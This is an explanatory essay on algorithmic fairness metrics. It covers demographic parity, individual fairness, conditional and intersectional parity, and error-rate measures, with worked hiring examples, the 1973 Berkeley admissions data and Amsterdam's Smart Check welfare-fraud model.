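Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a company, and 30 in each group are qualified. The company hires 20 from each group. It studies group A's applications closely, and everyone it hires from that group is qualified. From group B it picks 20 people at random. About 6 of them will be qualified, since 30% of the group's applicants are.

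| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, out of all applicants | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Hired, out of qualified applicants | 20 of 30 (67%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Hired, out of unqualified applicants | 0 of 70 (0%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Qualified, out of people hired | 20 of 20 (100%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The total variation distance is 0, yet a qualified applicant from group A is more than three times as likely to get a job as one from group B. Comparing whole score distributions would not reveal this disparity either. If the company ranked group A from 1 to 100 by merit and assigned the same ranks in group B at random, the groups would have equal selection rates at every threshold, and the Wasserstein distance would also be 0.

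All of this can happen without the company intending it. *Classification* points out that a company that has mostly hired from group A will understand that group better and have more data on it for training a model. The extra data causes unequal accuracy only if the groups differ in relevant ways. If a school grade predicted job performance equally well in both groups, what the model learned from group A would also work for group B.

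### The misleading track record

Suppose qualified employees succeed in the job and unqualified ones fail. The company's records will then show a success rate of 100% for group A and 30% for group B. A manager might conclude that group B's applicants are less able, although the two groups have equal base rates. The records omit the 24 qualified people from group B whom the company turned away. A model trained on these records would predict a lower chance of success for people from group B, and if the company then stopped hiring from that group, it would never collect the evidence that the model was wrong.

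*Classification* compares this to the "glass cliff". Firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executive when the firm is already struggling, and white men are likely to replace them if it then does badly. The cause is different, since the people appointed may be excellent, but in both cases poor results reflect the circumstances of the appointment and are weak evidence of the group's ability.

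Dwork and colleagues call the hiring version a self-fulfilling prophecy. In its deliberate form, someone picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against choosing more of them. In a milder form, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, and the firm meets the target without taking care to invite the strongest ones. Their only source for this practice is a private communication, which is weak evidence of how often it happens.

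With the numbers above, if the company used the milder form, interviewed 20 people from each group and learned who was qualified, it would hire 20 from group A and 6 from group B. The groups would have equal interview rates, but their hiring rates would differ by 14 percentage points. Parity in interviews does not carry over to jobs, because the company learns more about the applicants from the interviews.

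### Other unfair ways to reach parity

An employer can also choose the wrong people by applying the same rule to everyone. Dwork and colleagues imagine a culture that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of society does the opposite. An organisation that looks for talent among economists could hire equal shares of both groups, yet get the less talented members of that culture and the most talented people from the rest of society. Hiding group membership from the recruiters would not fix this, because the error comes from ignoring it.

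Careful selection can also be unfair to individuals when base rates differ. Suppose a third group, C, has 100 applicants, only 10 of them qualified. To match the 20% hiring rate, the company must hire 10 unqualified people from group C while it rejects 10 qualified people from group A. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) criticises parity in hiring on these grounds. Supporters of parity might accept this result if unjust circumstances caused the difference in qualifications.

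In another example from Dwork and colleagues, an advertiser shows a product to members of a protected group who are likely to want it, and to an equal share of people outside the group who are very unlikely to want it. If 100 people in the group click and only one person outside it does, someone who clicks is almost certainly a member, even though being shown the advertisement reveals nothing about membership.

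Parity for a group also does not protect a smaller group inside it. Suppose that a fifth of HIV-positive people have AIDS, and that an advertising network puts everyone with AIDS in one category along with a fifth of HIV-negative people. The category satisfies parity for HIV status, but an advertiser who refuses to deal with anyone in it excludes everyone with AIDS. The advertiser also loses a fifth of its HIV-negative business. Dwork and colleagues describe the loss from this tactic as small, but that is true only when the targeted subgroup is a small part of the protected group.

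The paper's appendix lists several other kinds of discrimination. A parity check would usually detect open discrimination and redlining, since both lower a group's selection rate. It would not detect "reverse tokenism", in which a bank rejects one outstanding applicant from outside the protected group so that it can cite that rejection when a member of the group complains. One rejection among 100 applicants changes the selection rate by only one percentage point.

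Developers who correct a biased model can also choose quite freely whose decisions to change. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) compared correction methods that performed equally well on accuracy and fairness measures. On COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants, the share of people whose prediction changed differed by up to 15% between methods that aim for demographic parity. Methods that adjust a finished model's outputs generally changed fewer predictions than methods that build a new model.

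*Reranking individuals* (2024) adds that correction methods change the order of people within each group, and that developers overlook this. Reordering can help if the original model was biased within groups as well as between them. Otherwise, the study recommends methods that change the training data or process only when they rank the people in each group more accurately.

### Treating similar people similarly

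Dwork and colleagues' alternative is a rule about individuals, usually called individual fairness. The procedure gives each person x a decision distribution M(x), which lists that person's chance of each decision. Someone must also supply a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the task in question. The rule, known in mathematics as a Lipschitz condition, is:

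TV(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y

For a yes/no decision, this means that two people's chances of selection can differ by at most the distance between them. In the hiring example, suppose the distance between two applicants is 0 if both are qualified or both are unqualified, and 1 otherwise. Even if the company chose its 20 hires from group A at random from the 30 qualified applicants, a qualified applicant would have a 67% chance in group A and a 20% chance in group B. These chances differ by 0.47, but the distance between the two applicants is 0, so the company breaks the rule.

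If the company picked its 20 by surname, it would treat identical candidates differently, so the rule requires a lottery. Sharp cut-offs can also break the rule. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and d is the difference between two people's scores. A threshold of 0.5 would always hire someone who scores 0.51 and always reject someone who scores 0.49, although the distance between them is only 0.02. An employer who wanted to be certain of hiring people who score 1 and rejecting people who score 0 would have to give everyone a chance of being hired equal to their score.

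Giving everybody the same chance always satisfies the rule, even if the result is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker assign a loss, a number for how bad the decision would be, to each possible decision about each person. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then finds the procedure with the lowest expected loss that obeys the rule for every pair of people, which means 19,900 pairs for 200 applicants.

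They also offer a version that limits ratios instead of differences. At a distance of 0.1, one person's chance of any decision can be at most about 1.11 times the other's. This prevents a procedure from giving one of two similar people a 1% chance of a scholarship and the other no chance, which the first version allows if they are at least 0.01 apart.

### When similar treatment produces parity

Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees parity only when the groups are similar. Their theorem measures this similarity with the earth mover's distance, applied here to people rather than scores. The distance is the smallest average d(x, y) that can be achieved by pairing the members of group A with the members of group B. When d is a metric with values of at most 1, this distance equals the largest parity gap that any individually fair procedure can have.

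The gap in selection rates is the average difference in selection chances across the pairs. Within each pair, that difference is at most d(x, y), so the gap cannot exceed the average distance under any pairing. The rest of the proof uses linear programming theory to show that some permitted procedure produces a gap equal to the smallest of these average distances.

Groups A and B each have 30 qualified applicants out of 100, so we can pair everyone in A with someone in B at distance 0, and every permitted procedure satisfies parity. Group C has only 10 qualified applicants, so 20 of the 100 pairs between A and C must join a qualified person to an unqualified one. The earth mover's distance between A and C is therefore 0.20, and hiring every qualified applicant produces that gap, with hiring rates of 30% in A and 10% in C.

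When the groups are very different, parity and individual fairness together can leave almost no room for judgement. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender with a better and a worse loan offer. In a population of 1,000, their proportions give a minority of 100 people, 90 of them with low credit scores, and a majority of 900, also with 90 low scorers. Suppose that people in the same credit band must have the same chance of seeing the better offer, p for low scorers and q for high scorers. Parity then requires:

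0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q

This holds only when p = q, so the lender must ignore credit scores. But without parity, a hostile lender could show low scorers an offensive advertisement. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, while treating similar people alike.

Their compromise keeps parity and requires similar treatment only within each group. It matches each minority member to majority members who are as close as possible, and gives that person the same chances as the matches. Without close matches, the careless company could meet both requirements, since everyone in group B has the same 20% chance. Close matching rules this out by pairing qualified people in one group with qualified people in the other.

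### Who decides which people are similar

The main objection to individual fairness is that someone has to supply the distance. Dwork and colleagues accept that justifying this distance is among the most challenging parts of their approach, but reply that institutions already use such measures, for example when lenders rely on credit scores or colleges combine grades with test results. They want these measures made public so that people can criticise and improve them, and suggest that a regulator could impose one or a civil rights organisation could propose one.

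Existing measures may not be good enough, though. A credit score ranks people by quality on a single scale, but it can carry the biases of past lending. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* similarly objects that hiring the person with better grades is not fair if the grades themselves depend on ethnicity.

Dwork and colleagues respond that the distance can be adjusted. If unequal access to resources has held a group back, one could count its strongest members as similar to the strongest members of the other group. Some colleges do something similar by adding points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores. This answers the objection about biased measurements, but the dispute about fairness then becomes one about how large the adjustment should be.

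They also suggest that machine learning could estimate distances within a group, while human experts help with comparisons between groups. In the hiring example, 10,000 of the 19,900 pairs contain one member of each group, and the unfairness lies only in those pairs. They leave open how few expert judgements would be enough. The objection therefore still stands wherever people cannot agree on who is comparable.

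### Comparing the reasons behind predictions

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose a criterion called equal treatment, which needs neither a distance between people nor the true outcomes. It compares how much each feature contributes to the groups' predictions, measured with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value for one person is its average effect on the prediction across every possible order of adding the features. One person's values add up to the difference between that person's prediction and the average prediction.

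Equal treatment holds when the full set of contributions has the same distribution in every group. It implies demographic parity, because anyone can calculate the prediction from the contributions. The reverse is false, since different contributions can add up to the same total. Suppose that a hiring model adds points for a test and an interview:

| Group | Test points | Interview points | Total |
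|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50 or 60 | 10 | 50, 60 or 70 |
| B | 10 | 40, 50 or 60 | 50, 60 or 70 |

If the three totals are equally common in each group, parity is exact, but the test raises group A's scores and lowers group B's.

To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues split a dataset into three parts. They train the model on the first part, then calculate the contributions on the second and use them to train another classifier, the "inspector", to guess each person's group. They measure the inspector's AUC on the third part, which is 0.5 if the inspector does no better than chance. For comparison, they train another inspector on the predictions alone.

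The table shows four results from Californian census data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov figures are again probably distances, although the study labels them p-values.

| Prediction | Pair of groups | AUC from contributions | AUC from predictions | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Same address as a year earlier | Asian and Black | 0.672 | 0.503 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
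| Same address as a year earlier | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| Has a job | White and Other | 0.695 | 0.524 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

In the first row, the groups' selection rates would differ by at most about two percentage points at any threshold. Yet the inspector could often use the contributions to distinguish the groups. Across the commuting predictions, the features that differed most were generally education, citizenship and area. As a check, Mougan and colleagues assigned people to groups at random in the income data, and the AUC fell to 0.501.

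The exact values are uncertain because the study's text gives a range of 0.50 to 0.60 for the commuting AUCs, while its table has values up to 0.677. The AUC also depends on the inspector. For one income model, it ranged from 0.634 with a decision tree to 0.821 with logistic regression, so a value near 0.5 may only mean that the inspector was weak.

The criterion also probably doesn't capture equal treatment in the ordinary sense. The company that adds up test and interview points uses the same formula for everybody, but it fails the criterion because the groups have different strengths. Careless selection, however, can pass. Suppose a model uses a single test score that has the same distribution in both groups but predicts performance only in group A. The score's contributions are identically distributed, but the true positive rates could still be 67% in group A and 20% in group B.

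### Which failures equal error rates would catch

Equal error rates require the true and false positive rates to match across groups, which rules out unequal accuracy that demographic parity allows. This requirement still allows arbitrary treatment that affects both groups to the same extent.

| Way of satisfying or nearly satisfying parity | Would equal error rates catch it? |
|---|---|
| Careful hiring from group A, random hiring from group B | Yes. The true positive rates are 67% and 20%, and the false positive rates are 0% and 20%. |
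| Equal hiring from groups A and C | Yes. The true positive rates are 67% and 100%. |
| Looking for talent only among economists | Yes if the recorded outcome is talent, but possibly not if it is knowledge of economics. |
| Advertising to interested people in one group and uninterested people in the other | Yes, if the outcome is interest in the product. |
| Refusing a category that contains everyone with AIDS | No, if the outcome is unrelated to HIV status and illness. |
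| Rejecting one outstanding applicant as a token | Barely. With 30 qualified applicants, the true positive rate changes by about 3 points. |
| Choosing 20 of the 30 qualified applicants in each group by surname | No. Both groups have rates of 67% and 0%. |
| Hiring at random from both groups | No. All the rates are 20%. |

The last row shows that the company could equalise its error rates by selecting carelessly from group A as well. A tool that cannot judge any candidate would also pass a test for equal error rates. *Classification* argues more hopefully that reporting error rates for each group encourages decision-makers to collect better data and build better models. It also warns that equal error rates do no good if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of merit.

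Most employers cannot calculate these rates because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. In the hiring example, staff records show that 6 of the 20 people hired from group B succeeded. The records would look the same if group B had contained only 6 qualified applicants and the company had hired all 6, but the true positive rate would then be 100% instead of 20%.

One remedy is to accept a random sample of applicants and see how they do. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* notes that doing this for loans could be costly for lenders and society. The careless company already has such a sample for group B, because it hired from that group at random. The 30% success rate among those hires is a fair estimate of group B's base rate. The 100% success rate among its hires from group A is not a reliable estimate of that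 group's base rate, because the company hand-picked them.

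## Parity overall and within subgroups: Berkeley admissions

An organisation can have zero divergence overall and still have large gaps in every part of it. The best-known real case is the reverse. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a much smaller share of women than of men to its graduate programmes, although few of its departments showed a clear gap. Both patterns are possible because a group's overall admission rate is the average of its rates in each department, weighted by how many of its members applied there.

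### Graduate admissions in 1973

For the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to Berkeley's graduate programmes. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives admission rates of 44% for men and 35% for women. If Berkeley had admitted women at the overall rate for men and women combined, it would have admitted about 277 more women.

In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked for the source of the gap in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*. They compared men's and women's admission rates within each department, because each department chose its own students. Few departments had a statistically significant gap, and about as many seemed to favour women as men. When they pooled the departments in a way that allowed for how hard each was to get into, they found a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

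The table shows the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications. The figures come from the University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*. The last column gives the total variation distance between the distributions of admission decisions for men and women.

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted | Distance |
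|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | 0.20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | 0.05 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 0.03 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | 0.02 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 0.04 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | 0.01 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | 0.14 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but their pooled rate was about 14 percentage points lower than men's because most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and 51% of the men applied to one of them, compared with only 7% of the women.

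Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. In this paradox, a pattern that appears within several groups of data disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Berkeley is an imperfect example because departments C and E slightly favoured men.

### Splitting the pooled gap in two

A little algebra separates the gaps inside departments from the effect of where people applied. For each department l, write a(l) and b(l) for the admission rates of men and women, and p(l) and q(l) for the shares of men and women who applied there. Then:

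pooled gap = Σ w(l) × [a(l) − b(l)] + Σ r(l) × [p(l) − q(l)]

Here w(l) is the average of p(l) and q(l), and r(l) is the average of a(l) and b(l). For the six departments, the sum for gaps inside departments is −0.035, a slight advantage for women. The sum for application choices is 0.177, and the two add up to the pooled gap of 0.142. If every department had admitted both sexes at the average of its two rates, the pooled gap would have grown to almost 18 percentage points.

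The size of the women's advantage depends on how the departments are weighted. The University of Pennsylvania calculates that if both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants together, the pooled admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of this difference comes from department A, because the gaps in the other five nearly cancel. If both sexes had applied in the men's proportions, women would have been 7 points ahead, and in the women's proportions, both rates would have been 30%. The finding that women had a small advantage is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least in these departments, but women do not have the lower rate under any of the three weightings.

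### A pooled distance of zero

Now suppose that a university has two departments, and that 100 men and 100 women apply to each.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0 |

The university as a whole satisfies demographic parity exactly, but both departments are far from satisfying it. Switching to another divergence would not reveal the departmental gaps, because the pooled distributions are identical and any divergence between them is zero. The gaps still matter to applicants, since a better chance of admission in history does not help a woman who wants to study chemistry.

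An auditor could detect the problem by recording the department together with the decision. This would give four possible results, such as "admitted by department 1" and "rejected by department 2", and a distance of 0.20 between men and women. The method works here only because both sexes applied to the two departments in equal numbers. At Berkeley, the same calculation would mix admission decisions with application choices, and the distributions of men's and women's applications across the six departments were already 0.44 apart.

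Gaps don't have to point in opposite directions to disappear. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* has an invented lender that approves 50% of men and 50% of women, although men are ahead by 20 points at every level of income:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
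| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The women in this example have higher incomes than the men, which exactly offsets their worse treatment. In the formula above, the gaps within income levels contribute 0.20 and the difference in incomes contributes −0.20. In the two-department example, the gaps within departments cancel each other in the first sum, and the second sum is also zero.

### Conditional demographic parity

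Conditional demographic parity requires parity separately within each level of a relevant factor, such as the department or the income band. For every decision d and every level l that occurs in both groups:

P(decision = d | group A, factor = l) = P(decision = d | group B, factor = l)

Any of the usual divergences can measure the departure at one level. A single figure for the whole procedure then requires a way to combine the levels, and the combination must not let positive and negative gaps cancel. With total variation distance, which is never negative, a weighted average does this:

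conditional distance = Σ weight(l) × TV(A, B at level l)

This is 0.20 for both the two-department university and the lender. For the six Berkeley departments, it is 0.064 if each department is weighted by its number of applicants and 0.058 if all are weighted equally. Another possible summary is the largest distance at any level, which is 0.20.

The choice of weights can hide a minority's disadvantage. The optimal-transport study describes a lender with ten times as many female as male applicants. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 women have high incomes and 90 of the 100 men have low ones. The lender treats high earners alike, but among low earners it approves women 30 points more often than men. Weighting each income group by its number of applicants gives a conditional distance of 0.05, although nine out of ten men face the 30-point gap. Weighting by the average of the two sexes' income distributions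 gives 0.15.

The definition also gives no result for levels that contain only one group. If no women apply to a department, nobody can know how it would have treated them. Continuous factors such as exact income have the same problem because hardly any two people share a value, so auditors sort the values into bands. A wide band includes people with quite different incomes, so some of the gap between groups within it may still reflect income.

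*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a test for rankings that accounts for many factors at once. The test removes the parts of a person's rank and group membership that their other recorded characteristics can predict, then measures whether what remains of the two is still related. If it is, people with the same recorded characteristics tend to rank differently depending on their group.

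### Models trained for overall parity

Training a model to satisfy overall parity often reduces conditional gaps too, but considerable gaps can remain. The optimal-transport study compared several methods on four datasets, including Wasserstein regularisation, which penalises the distance between the groups' overall score distributions, and FairBiT, which penalises the distances within each level of the chosen factor.

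In one experiment, the models predicted whether each of 1,885 people had ever used cannabis. The groups were men and women, and the factor was education, in nine levels. The table gives averages over ten runs. The AUC measures how well the scores separate users from non-users. The conditional gap is the average Wasserstein distance between men's and women's score distributions at the same level of education. Its size depends on how the scores are scaled, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

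| Model | AUC | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.85 | 6.35 |
| Strongest penalty on the overall distance | 0.79 | 2.08 |
| Strongest penalty on the conditional distances | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Education as the only input | 0.60 | 0 |

The overall penalty left about a third of the conditional gap, and raising its weight from 0.77 to 10 only reduced the gap from 2.14 to 2.08. FairBiT removed 94% of the gap and predicted slightly better. A model can trivially achieve conditional parity by ignoring everything except the chosen factor, but it then loses most of its usefulness (last row).

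The results on the other datasets are less clear. On Adult, with occupation as the factor, the two strongest penalties left similar gaps of 3.25 and 3.01. On records of American law students, the overall penalty reduced the conditional gap from 15.4 to 0.05, while FairBiT left a gap of 5.5. But the model trained with the overall penalty had a prediction error of 0.86, worse than the 0.81 of a model that used only the admission test score. A model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies every kind of parity, and the penalty had probably made this model's predictions nearly the same for everyone.

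### Which factors are legitimate

How fair conditional parity is depends on the factor it conditions on, and mathematics can't determine which factor to use. The optimal-transport study calls such factors "legitimate" and leaves the choice to the user. Its experiments used occupation for predicting income, test scores for predicting law school grades, and a community's median income for predicting its crime rate. People could reasonably object to any of these. Treating occupation as legitimate, for instance, means accepting whatever kept women out of better-paid jobs.

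The argument for conditioning on department at Berkeley is that each admissions committee could choose only among its own applicants. Department F's committee, for example, had no control over how easy it was to get into department A. The comparison within departments is therefore the relevant test of whether committees discriminated against women, and it gives little evidence that they did.

But women's choice of department may itself reflect unequal opportunity, as Bickel and colleagues themselves argued. They thought that upbringing and earlier schooling had steered women away from the departments that were easier to enter, which tended to require more mathematics, and towards fields that were more crowded, had less funding and offered worse job prospects. On this view the pooled gap reflects real unequal opportunity, even though the admissions committees didn't cause it.

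The university also had some control over the pooled gap, because the number of places in each department affects how hard it is to enter. If Berkeley had doubled the places in departments C to F, and each had admitted twice as many men and twice as many women, the pooled admission rates for the six departments would have been 57% for men and 55% for women. The gap would have fallen from 14 points to 2 without any committee changing its relative treatment of the sexes. So a committee can reasonably defend itself with the conditional figures, but the university can't use them to show that women have an equal chance of a graduate education.

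The objection is strongest when the decision-maker produced the factor being conditioned on. A firm that promotes men faster than women and then pays everyone of the same rank equally satisfies parity in pay conditional on rank. Conditioning on rank hides the effect of the firm's own promotions on pay.

Refusing to condition on anything has drawbacks too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that a ranking may differ by gender only because of a relevant qualification, and that forcing parity could make the ranking less useful. Its example is education, which is also a standard example of unequal opportunity. Probably no general rule settles these cases. An auditor can at least name the conditioning factors before seeing the results, since anyone who tries enough factors is likely to find one that shrinks the gap. The auditor can also publish the pooled distance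 beside the conditional one.

### Intersecting groups

Gaps can also cancel out between groups defined by two protected characteristics. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, with 100 men and 100 women from each of two races, X and Y. The employer hires every man of race X and every woman of race Y, and nobody else.

| Hired | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race X | 100% | 0% | 50% |
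| Race Y | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The distance between men and women is 0, and so is the distance between the races. But the distance between men and women of the same race is 1, the largest possible. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering". *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to a 2018 paper by Michael Kearns and co-workers.

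This is the two-department example again, with race in place of department and the most extreme rates possible. An employer might defend a gap between departments, but would find it much harder to defend one between races. Requiring parity between the sexes within each race is therefore not enough, since a rule that hired everyone of race X and nobody of race Y would satisfy it. Requiring parity between the races as well rules this out, and the two requirements together are equivalent to parity across all four subgroups.

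Lee and colleagues show that parity across all subgroups guarantees parity for each characteristic separately. For example, the men's selection rate is an average of the rates for men of each race, so if all the subgroups have the same rate, men as a whole have it too. But parity for each characteristic separately does not guarantee parity across all subgroups.

Merging categories causes a similar problem. Earlier researchers often reduced ethnicity in the COMPAS data on American defendants to white and non-white. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to equalise average predicted reoffending rates between those two categories, the gap between them shrank, but differences remained between men and women and among the ethnic groups within "non-white". Training on sex and the full list of ethnicities together brought the subgroups' averages much closer.

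Their penalty for this is based on distance covariance. It measures whether pairs of people who differ more in their protected characteristics also tend to differ more in their predictions, and it is zero only when the predictions are independent of the characteristics. They treat each person's characteristics as one list, so the measure detects patterns that depend on sex and race jointly. It can also handle age without sorting people into bands. They set the penalty's strength by weighing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the subgroups' predictions against the loss of accuracy.

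### Auditing many small subgroups

The obvious remedy, checking every subgroup, works only when each subgroup has enough people, and the number of subgroups grows quickly. With q yes/no characteristics there are 2^q subgroups, so ten characteristics produce 1,024. A dataset of 5,000 people would then have fewer than five in each on average, and changing one person's decision in a subgroup of five moves its selection rate by 20 percentage points. Even Berkeley's department B had only 25 female applicants, so its five-point gap between men and women is equivalent to the decision on about one woman.

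Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, analyse how this affects an audit that compares each group with everyone outside it and reports the largest distance. They prove a limit on how far the measured value can exceed the true one. Part of that limit is proportional to:

√[ln(2nM) / m]

where n is the number of people, M is the number of groups checked and m is the size of the smallest group or, if smaller, of the remainder it is compared with. The number of groups matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. With 10,000 people, going from 10 groups to 1,000 increases this term by only 17% if m stays the same. Shrinking m from 1,000 to 100 more than triples it. The difficulty is therefore mainly the size of the groups, and an auditor can safely check many overlapping groups as long as all of them are large.

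Kim and colleagues therefore propose checking only subgroups above a minimum size, and also checking each characteristic on its own. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applicants have a disability, and that seven other yes/no characteristics spread them evenly over 128 subgroups. Each subgroup then has one or two disabled applicants, so an audit limited to large subgroups would miss an employer who rejected all 200. Comparing all disabled applicants with everyone else would reveal the pattern. Auditors can also check pairs of characteristics when the resulting groups are large enough.

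This still leaves the smallest subgroups unexamined. Kearns and co-workers instead weighted each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size, but then a gap of 50 points in a subgroup with 1% of the population counts for only half a point. Other researchers have used Bayesian methods, which use data from larger subgroups to help estimate results for smaller ones. These estimates are steadier, but they depend on the small subgroups resembling the larger ones, and the audit may be meant to find out whether they do.

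*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues against applying one fixed limit to subgroups of every size. Small subgroups often exceed such a limit by chance, while a real gap in a large subgroup can stay below it. The thesis proposes a standard significance test for large subgroups and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also defines a "no-power zone", where a subgroup has too few people for the test to detect a gap of a given size. In that zone, a measured distance near zero is not evidence of parity. The auditor can collect more data or merge the subgroup with others, but merging brings back the risk that gaps in opposite directions will cancel out.

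## Parity and equal error rates: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

When base rates differ, a decision that carries any information about the true outcome cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates. This conflict may explain only a small part of the gap between groups' decision rates. The first version of Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to choose which welfare applications to investigate, flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Unequal base rates account for only about 2 points of that 18-point gap, and unequal error rates account for the rest.

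### A model for choosing whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organisations.

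In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which would take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. They projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how it arrives at each score. Applications scoring above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy". According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checks whether the case deserves investigation, another investigates and a third decides.

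The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates asked the city to abandon the project. They argued that the intrusion was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

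### Why the city counted wrongful flags

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It therefore compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This is different from the false positive rate, which counts only people who do not have the outcome. It is also different from the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. The three are related:

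share of group wrongly flagged = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate = selection rate × false discovery rate

City officials rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was too narrow, measuring the model's efficiency but not the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general guide for the city's developers, contains a decision tree that can lead to the same measure. It does so when a developer cares more about errors than representation, trusts the labels, plans a punitive intervention and wants to protect everyone in a group regardless of the true outcome. The handbook adds that an agency can calculate the measure without knowing the true outcomes for people it never investigated, because the measure requires only the number of wrongful flags and the size of the group.

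One part of this path fits Smart Check badly, because the city had reason to distrust its labels. The handbook suggests other approaches when labels are untrustworthy, such as counterfactual fairness, which is based on how a decision would change if a person's characteristics were different.

The measure can also hide unequal treatment of honest people. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another deserve investigation, and a model wrongly flags 12% of all the people in each group. The false positive rate, which counts only honest people, is then 12/40 = 30% in the first group and 12/60 = 20% in the second. An honest person in the first group is 1.5 times as likely to face a needless investigation.

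### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

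The city tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
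| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Share of whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Non-Dutch applicants are worse off by three of the measures, but Dutch applicants have the higher false discovery rate, which means a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

Lighthouse obtained figures for three sets of cases (the training and test data, the first test and the later pilot) but does not state which set this table describes. The ratio of wrongful flags, 17.68 / 13.70 = 1.29, matches the 30% from the first test, but the table implies that about half of the applicants deserved investigation, which resembles the training data much more than ordinary applications. The figures can therefore help explain how the model's gaps arose in one sample, but they are poor evidence of how many welfare applicants in Amsterdam make errors.

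Caution is also warranted because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests themselves and returned only totals. When they reran parts of the original analysis, they could not fully reproduce their own results.

To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases they did the reverse. This weakens the link between nationality and the label. For example, if 60 of 100 people in a group have the label, a developer can weight each of them by 5/6 and each of the other 40 by 5/4, so that each set counts as 50 people.

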